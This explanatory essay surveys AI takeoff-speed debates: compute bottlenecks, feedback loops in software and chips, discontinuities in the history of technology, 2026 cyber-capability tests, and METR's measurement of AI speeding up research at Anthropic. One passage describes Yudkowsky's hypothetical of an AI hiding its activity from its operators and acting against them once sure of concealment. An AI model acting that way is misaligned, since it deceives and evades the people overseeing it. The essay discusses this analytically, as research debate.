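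Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from the range of published estimates 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The result about automation is also less secure than it looks, because it uses 96 mostly software tasks to represent all AI research. He assumes that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle removes the same fraction of the remaining human work, which rules out from the start the possibility that one skill stays hard to automate. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

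### Can thinking replace experiments?

If AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does today, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The estimate comes from dividing the amount of text the company's chips can generate in a day by the amount a model generates while doing a researcher's daily work. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers.

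The chips available for experiments would not multiply in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 percent to the final training of models it released. Researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they try it, and millions of new researchers would have to share the same machines.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Below 1, they are complements, and extra thinking helps less and less. At zero, they work like lorries and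 drivers, where a second driver is no use without a second lorry.

With an elasticity *σ* below 1, research has a maximum speed even if the supply of thinking is infinite. In the formula economists usually use, the maximum speed-up is

(1 / *s*)^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

where *s* is the share of research output that depends on computing power at the start.

| Elasticity | Maximum speed-up if *s* is one half | Maximum speed-up if *s* is two thirds |
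|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 512 | 38 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between workers and machinery at 0.7. Epoch AI used that figure to argue that a software explosion could stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. In the middle column of the table, raising the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the limit a hundredfold. The limit also depends on the starting share. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, which makes the right-hand column the more realistic of the two.

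Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself, using data on wages, staff, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this pattern they calculated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that research labor could replace computing power fairly easily.

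Their second calculation gave the opposite answer. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. Those runs grew so fast that a near-full-size experiment became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each unit of computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more of these large experiments, and a company with a fixed stock of chips can't run more of them. Better software doesn't help, because it makes the experiments and the largest model more efficient in the same proportion.

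Neither result is strong evidence. Both come from 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Their elasticities would be unaffected if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over the decade. The second could be further off, because it is about the number of large experiments, which is fixed by the assumed ratio. The later estimate for OpenAI implies that research used nine times as much computing power as final training, rather than a third as much.

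Later work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, calls the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, also describe the evidence as mixed. They conclude that a software explosion is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do. Experiments may not have to, since researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions on all sides are shakier than most people realise.

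### The case that chips would bind late

Tom Davidson argues against the manufacturing comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Studies of manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varies about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also involve more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Davidson thinks it implausible that the maximum speed-up is below tenfold, because a large number of thinkers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failing ones early.

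His best argument comes from the history of AI. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so far fewer near-full-size experiments were possible. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

This makes an elasticity of zero hard to believe, but it doesn't show that software would keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Training runs were growing throughout that decade, and some improvements only pay off at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains when training uses a lot of computing power and small ones when it uses little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which AI capability *C* depends on software quality *A* and training computing power *T* as follows:

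*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*

While *A* is smaller than *T*, better software raises capability in proportion. Once *A* reaches *T*, further improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips. If most past progress depended on more chips in this way, then estimates of *r* from that period are too high for a world where the number of chips has stopped growing. But researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more chips, and might look for other methods if the supply stopped growing.

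Davidson thought the elasticity most likely lay between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a limited supply of chips hardly slows research when AI does up to a thousand times as much thinking as people did, but slows it a lot at a hundred thousand times. After allowing for this bottleneck, he put the chance of a software explosion, meaning growth of at least five orders of magnitude in effective compute within a year, at 10 to 40 percent. So even if AI thinking can substitute for chips fairly well, the supply of chips could still stop an explosion after it has started.

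### Three loops with different delays

If a lack of chips stalls progress in software, AI can work on improving chips and making more of them. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, it improves chip technology by doing the research of companies such as Nvidia, the equipment maker ASML and the manufacturer TSMC. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories and do the mining and construction this requires.

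| Loop | Main delay | Odds that it accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print a stock of chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy on Earth |

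These are the odds that progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the work in that loop, setting aside regulation and conflict. The odds are higher for loops with longer delays, so the loop that could move fastest is also the least likely to keep accelerating.

The figure for production is high because the process is simple. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so growth is exponential, and any improvement in the robots' design makes it faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could slow this growth, although past innovation has more than made up for shortages. In chip technology, each doubling of research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That figure reflects spending on equipment as well as thinking, so more thinking alone would achieve less.

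Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 75 percent for the first two loops together and 90 percent for all three. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be about 82 percent for the first two and 96 percent for all three. The lower figures make sense if the same mistake could affect several estimates at once. None of these numbers comes from a statistical model, and Forethought's report calls them very rough.

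Estimates of the room for improvement are just as uncertain. Davidson and colleagues guessed that the first AI to match top human experts might need 10^29 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human's lifetime of learning. Closing that gap would gain five orders of magnitude, and they added seven more for software that learns more efficiently than the brain, with very wide uncertainty. Chips might improve a hundredfold with present methods, and a millionfold if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy an ordinary computer needs to erase a bit. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add nine orders of magnitude to production. Forethought reckons that three orders of magnitude are roughly equivalent to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the twelve from software alone would allow four such steps.

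A companion note, Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), considers the handover from human to AI research in each loop, which could take anywhere from months to decades. Software should change over most abruptly, because the tasks are similar to one another, AI companies have plenty of data on them, and nobody has to build anything. Software could also get the largest initial speed-up. In chip design, interviewed experts thought that an AI designer working at 100 times human speed might make hardware progress two to four times as fast. Production would get the smallest initial speed-up, since new factories take years to build. Companies can meanwhile move existing chips from other uses into AI training, but only until there are none left to move.

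### Gradual, bumpy or rapid

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways in which the loops could combine:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress, even together. AI improves at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until automated industry starts to multiply chips. Growth then speeds up over a long period, and effective compute eventually doubles every few months or faster.
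- **Bumpy.** Software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows down. Later, better chips and more factories start a second acceleration, slow at first and eventually very fast.
- **Rapid.** Software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI finds ways to refit and build factories much faster, so the other loops take over before software has noticeably slowed.

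In the bumpy scenario, people who saw only the slowdown in software might easily conclude that the Singularity had failed to arrive, even while the factories that would restart rapid progress were under construction. A software explosion that stopped after three orders of magnitude would still have produced AI about one GPT generation better than before. If that AI could do the work of chip engineers, it would start the next loop from a much stronger position than people would.

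People would also get less warning of a software explosion, because it happens inside a few companies, on chips they already own. An industrial explosion needs mines, power stations and factories that anyone can see, and it spreads control over more firms and countries. Forethought expects that a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, whereas growth through factories would favour countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states.

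### What delays do to an infinite curve

A minimum delay keeps growth finite for chips, as it does for software. In a simple version of Solomonoff's model, AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Suppose instead that each generation of chips takes at least six months, because factories need that long to change over. After four years, chips are only 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every six months, which is ordinary exponential growth at four times the original pace. After ten years they are about 65,000 times as fast as at the start.

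In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that every loop probably has a floor of this kind. Some turns of the loop take seconds, as when an AI rewrites the program that lets it use tools. But those change only a small part of the system, and the gains soon run out unless the model improves too. At the other extreme, inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

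He therefore expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is at first exponential, at a pace set by human researchers. It becomes super-exponential as AI shortens each turn of the loop, then exponential again at a much faster pace once the turns can't get any shorter. Finally it levels off at a ceiling, which could be a physical limit, a lack of training data or a weakness of the kind of AI involved. A formula that ends in infinity might predict progress very well during the second phase, but it would stop working when the turns stopped getting shorter, possibly long before AI came near its ceiling.

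Chan and colleagues calculate that if nothing else got in the way, full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about 17 months. They assume that the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, and that each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last. The ninth and final doubling would take about two weeks. Today's largest training runs take three months or more, so the forecast holds only if companies train models far faster or keep improving the same model without retraining it. Both are possible to some extent, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either can go.

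The minimum doubling time for factories is longer and less certain. Forethought speculates that effective compute might eventually double in about a day, roughly 100 times as fast as in recent years. As a precedent for fast chip production, the report cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers, and so the number of fly brains, within days. Nature can therefore build some kind of computer that fast, but a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software, and nobody has built a factory that copies itself.

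### The slower, industrial route

A weak version of the industrial loop already operates through money. Better AI earns more revenue and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips to train still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain acceleration without improvements in software. They report that the world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and the revenue of AI companies about threefold. Most of the spending still comes from investors rather than customers, so it depends on confidence that the growth will continue.

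That growth can't last unless the economy expands with it. If spending on chips tripled every year from 1 percent of world output, it would exceed the whole of world output in the fifth year, unless output had grown enormously by then. AI that runs mines and building sites could raise output that much, but AI that only helps to write software and prove theorems might not. The industrial route therefore depends on robotics, where progress has been relatively slow.

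An industrial explosion would also depend on people allowing the construction. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. An industrial explosion would need far more sites than that, and power stations to supply them, and neighbours and regulators could delay each one.

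## Whether ability could jump at a threshold

Scarce chips and slow factories limit how fast AI can improve itself, but they would do less to stop a jump in ability that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Human researchers might make one small change to an AI system and find that the new version can do far more than the old one. Vinge imagined this in 2008, with a single experiment finally getting things right.

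### Why a small change might do so much

AI may be missing a single idea that would make its ability jump. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the essayist Scott Alexander describes an insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into true intelligence, so that AI goes from far below the human level to human level or beyond with nothing in between. This could happen only if everything else the AI needs were already in place and half of the insight were almost useless. The transformer, perhaps the most important single idea in recent AI, didn't cause such a jump. It dates from 2017, and language models built on it improved over several years as companies trained larger ones. Nobody can rule out in advance that a different kind of idea would cause a jump.

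A machine can also be useless until its last part is in place. Yudkowsky's example is the Wright brothers, whose prototypes did not simply fly 80 percent slower than the finished aeroplane. The example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the Wrights' engineless glider had already flown about 190 metres in 1902, and their best powered flight on the first day in 1903 covered about 260. The engine made rapid progress possible, but it added little distance that first day.

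Spare hardware could make the change abrupt even if the software improves only slightly. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) started from a common argument that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would soon lead to human-level AI. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary of their talk, Sandberg (2010) pointed out that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of computer scientists had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depends on rare ideas that have to come one after another, in which case 10,000 people working for one year can't do what 1,000 people do in ten.

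If the software turns out to be easy, researchers will reach human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford the hardware to run it. They will have no computing power left for extra copies, and any intelligence explosion will at first go only as fast as hardware improves. If the software is hard, as Vinge expected, the hardware will be ready first. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, software that arrives 20 years after the hardware it needs could run in about 1,000 copies from the first day, or as one much faster mind. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives that name to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth.

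Every new model comes with a hardware overhang, even though AI companies now train their best models on about as much hardware as they can afford, which seems to resemble the early and gentle case. Training a large model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training has enough chips to run a great many copies. This is how OpenAI could run the equivalent of millions of researchers if its AI matched human experts. The better the previous model was, the less abrupt the effect, because the company was already running huge numbers of copies of it.

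### Does a worse version come first?

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their blogs whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might carry one project far ahead of everyone else. Hanson answered that progress comes from many small innovations spread across an economy. Because firms copy, buy and adapt one another's advances, he argued, one project would have to out-innovate nearly everyone else combined to get that far ahead.

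The AI systems of 2026 don't fully fit either view. They learn from human writing, which is consistent with Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But a single general model now does mathematics, programming and translation, whereas Hanson's view suggested that many specialised systems would trade with one another.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, took up the gradualist side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. His argument has three steps:

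1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much.
3. The incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that is already changing very fast.

Commercial incentives support the first step. If a slightly worse version would be worth a lot of money, some company has a reason to build it as soon as it can. There are exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases, which could have existed decades before they became common. But far more people are looking for improvements to AI than ever tried to improve luggage.

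Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in writing, and Yudkowsky disputed the second step. He argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the final system's ability, and that a system with 95 percent of the ability need not have 95 percent of the effect. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in Go performance with only a little new technology. But DeepMind had also put far more engineering effort into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier Go program, so greater investment explains part of the jump.

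Yudkowsky also asked where to find the company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 percent of Amazon's market value. This is a poor comparison, because customers may all choose the slightly better of two shops. The other company would then have a low market value even if its shop worked almost as well.

His best example is an AI deciding whether to act against its operators. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from them would have reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would probably catch it, but one that was sure of hiding everything could act. Its behaviour might therefore change all at once even though its ability to hide improved smoothly. A slightly worse version exists, as Christiano expects, but the operators learn nothing from it. The example assumes that the AI wants to act against its operators and can judge its chances accurately. If it often misjudged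 its chances, some weaker versions would act too early, which would warn the operators.

### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence that small changes can have large effects is the short step from ape to human brains. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology", yet only humans have reached the Moon. Natural selection works by adding relatively few genes. He infers that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like mind makes it far more general.

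Yudkowsky had made a more formal case in his 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. When he announced the paper in *New report*, he identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its abilities to build better minds. He treats human evolution as evidence that these returns can't be very low.

Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for making chimpanzees useful, and that the change may have been gradual by that measure. Abilities that are not being selected for can change abruptly, in technology as in biology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky objected that this explains why AI might follow a different path but doesn't show that it will. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change with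 very wide effects, so such changes exist.

Even if some change could make ability jump, researchers might not find it. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, one participant argued that only simple changes support a fast takeoff. The participant reasoned that some extremely complicated change would surely turn a weak system into a superintelligence, but that researchers are unlikely to find it in a single step.

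The change from ape to human was not so small by the standards of AI. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and AI companies have often increased training by more than that between one model and the next. *Homo erectus* is also a better candidate than chimpanzees for Christiano's slightly worse version. It made stone tools and spread from Africa across much of Asia, which no other ape had done.

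But *Homo erectus* changed its tools very little in more than a million years, which supports Yudkowsky's view. Culture that builds up over generations came later, and if that was the real threshold, AI may already have crossed it by learning from human writing. The ape comparison would then be weak evidence about future jumps.

### Slow takeoff in economic terms

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, whereas the world economy now takes roughly 25 years to double. According to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

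His "slow" takeoff is quick by other standards. In definitions that AI Impacts quotes, Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow only if it lasts decades or centuries, and moderate if it lasts months or years.

The definition also separates futures that hardly differ. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* supposes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. If human output stays fixed at 100, the economy develops like this:

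| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows at the same rate throughout, but for the first two years it is too small to matter much. World output doubles in the fifth year. In the four years before that, it grows 1.98-fold, just short of doubling, so this counts as a fast takeoff. If AI output grew as before but human output also rose by 3 percent a year, world output would more than double in those four years, and the takeoff would count as slow.

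Yudkowsky had a different complaint, that output can lag far behind ability. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads, and designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes months. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no four-year doubling first. Output has lagged so far. By December 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but the world economy was nowhere near growing by 19 percent a year. A four-year doubling could still come later, but anyone waiting for it as a warning might learn very late how capable AI has become.

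### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for jumps in the history of technology, and had examined 38 trends by 2020. For each new record, it calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the record represented. In its example, a measure rising by 2 units a year stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation called a jump of at least 100 years large, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

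Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one. The researchers had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly reports big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies from a separate list.

One of the ten was the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how gradual improvements produced it. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the best liners, but it couldn't fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles needed. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained both speed and range. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in 1919, they were about four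 times as fast as the fastest liner, and all the gains in speed since 1903 entered the record of crossing speeds at once.

People could have predicted this jump by plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by plotting Atlantic crossings alone. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which have to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. A jump in one measure may therefore be predictable from steady trends in others.

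The study gives some support to Christiano's account of evolution. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features that were mostly not the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22 trends. People seem to make smoother progress on what they are mainly trying to improve, though many of the jumps in this comparison were not robust.

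The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The ship lost money, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

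Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped by even ten years' worth of progress at once. This is weaker evidence of smoothness than it seems, because AI improves so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the efficiency of training language models has doubled every eight months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would be a 33,000-fold improvement, so even a much smaller jump could matter a great deal.

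Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends that had at least one sharp change in rate, 14 had such a change at the same time as a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models seemed to provide direct evidence of thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, defined an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper collected many examples. On some arithmetic problems, models scored close to zero across a wide range of sizes, then did much better once training passed a certain amount of computation.

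Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They found that most of the apparent jumps came from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some digits right, the same models improved smoothly.

The effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and the AI fails the whole job if it gets any step wrong. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*^20.

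| Reliability of each step | Jobs finished without help | Average number of failed steps if a person repairs each one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

If we count only finished jobs, an AI can appear to go suddenly from useless to good, even though it became reliable at each step gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that such a jump need not reflect any sudden change inside the model. But the jump can still matter in practice, because some nearly correct work is useless, such as a bridge with one section missing.

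The last column shows why Christiano could still be right. If people can step in when the AI fails, the AI saves them a lot of work long before it can finish a job alone, so its value rises gradually. A jump is more likely where nobody can step in, either because the AI works too fast or because its owner wants no people involved.

### Smooth scores and sudden passes in 2026

The clearest recent cases come from computer security, because testers measure it with both graded scores and all-or-nothing attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, on a simulated attack with 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview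 completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. Average progress rose by about a third, while the share of attempts completed rose from zero to 30 percent.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead of the trend. An earlier internal version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, which means much of the lead appeared late in development. This was a real jump, but a small one compared with those in aeroplanes or missiles.

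Epoch AI was less sure about a second apparent jump. The number of serious software flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after Mythos Preview became available to some of them. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much use.

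AISI shortened its estimate of how long cyber capabilities take to double from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. It was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

A more abrupt result followed on 1 December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders,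 and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

Constantin's figures also show continued improvement after the threshold. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The pass rate was already at its maximum, so a chart of pass rates would show no difference between the two models.

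Graded tests show a much less dramatic change between the same two generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on tasks involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. These are large gains for one generation, but they fall far short of a jump from never succeeding to always succeeding.

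Repeated attempts could account for much of the difference. A model that works for many hours can try a step again after failing. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, and the model gets ten tries at each. If each try has a 20 percent chance of working, the model completes the whole attack in about 10 percent of runs. If the chance is 40 percent, it completes the attack in about 89 percent. In this example, doubling the success rate of each try turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

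This explanation assumes that the weaker model had some chance at every step. AISI also saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not do these things at all, more tries would not have helped, and the result would be closer to Yudkowsky's missing component. Irregular's hardest category, Elite, may contain similar thresholds, since neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of its challenges.

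## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

A security test can show how capable a finished model is, but not whether AI helped its developers build it faster. The data that would show this, such as training records and the scores of unreleased models, are trade secrets. In 2026, METR was able to see much of this data at one company.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, and did not test the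 unreleased models itself.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that replots the data, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which implies an old rate of about 15.

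On the Epoch index, each doubling of software efficiency adds roughly the same number of points, so a straight line means exponential growth. If the line becomes twice as steep and then stays straight, growth is faster but still exponential. Growth is super-exponential only if the line keeps bending upwards.

The estimate is less precise than the interval suggests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

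The choice of index may matter too. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's. If AI is improving fastest at those tasks, Anthropic's index will rise faster than general ability. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, and said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

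METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

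Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the removed material, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, could help other developers speed up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding about takeoff, but it is also one of the hardest to check.

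### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In an essay published the day after it, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she argued that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of Anthropic's researchers. Her calculation has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. **AI has doubled the pace of progress.** This credits AI with the whole acceleration. If AI's share is 80 percent, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.
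2. **Software must have sped up by more than that.** Progress comes from better software and from more training compute, and the growth of training compute did not speed up. Software must therefore be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That range follows if software used to supply between half and two thirds of all progress. Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
3. **Labour must have sped up by more again.** Cotra assumes that research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, and is proportional to the square root of the two multiplied together. With the same chips, research that goes 2 to 3 times as fast needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
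4. **The easy ideas run out sooner.** Faster research makes the next improvement harder to find sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the figure might be about 10.

Cotra takes tenfold labour to mean that each researcher gets ten days of work done every day, including the reading, thinking and talking, not that there are ten times as many researchers. She notes that Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12, but it comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. She calls her own estimate very uncertain.

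The result depends heavily on the early steps, because the third step squares its input. If the first step uses 1.7 instead of 2, software is improving 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast, and the labour figure before the fourth step falls to between 4 and 6. If thinking is a worse substitute for experiments than Cotra assumes, the labour speed-up would have to be larger than her estimate, and if it is a poor enough substitute, no amount of labour could explain the doubling.

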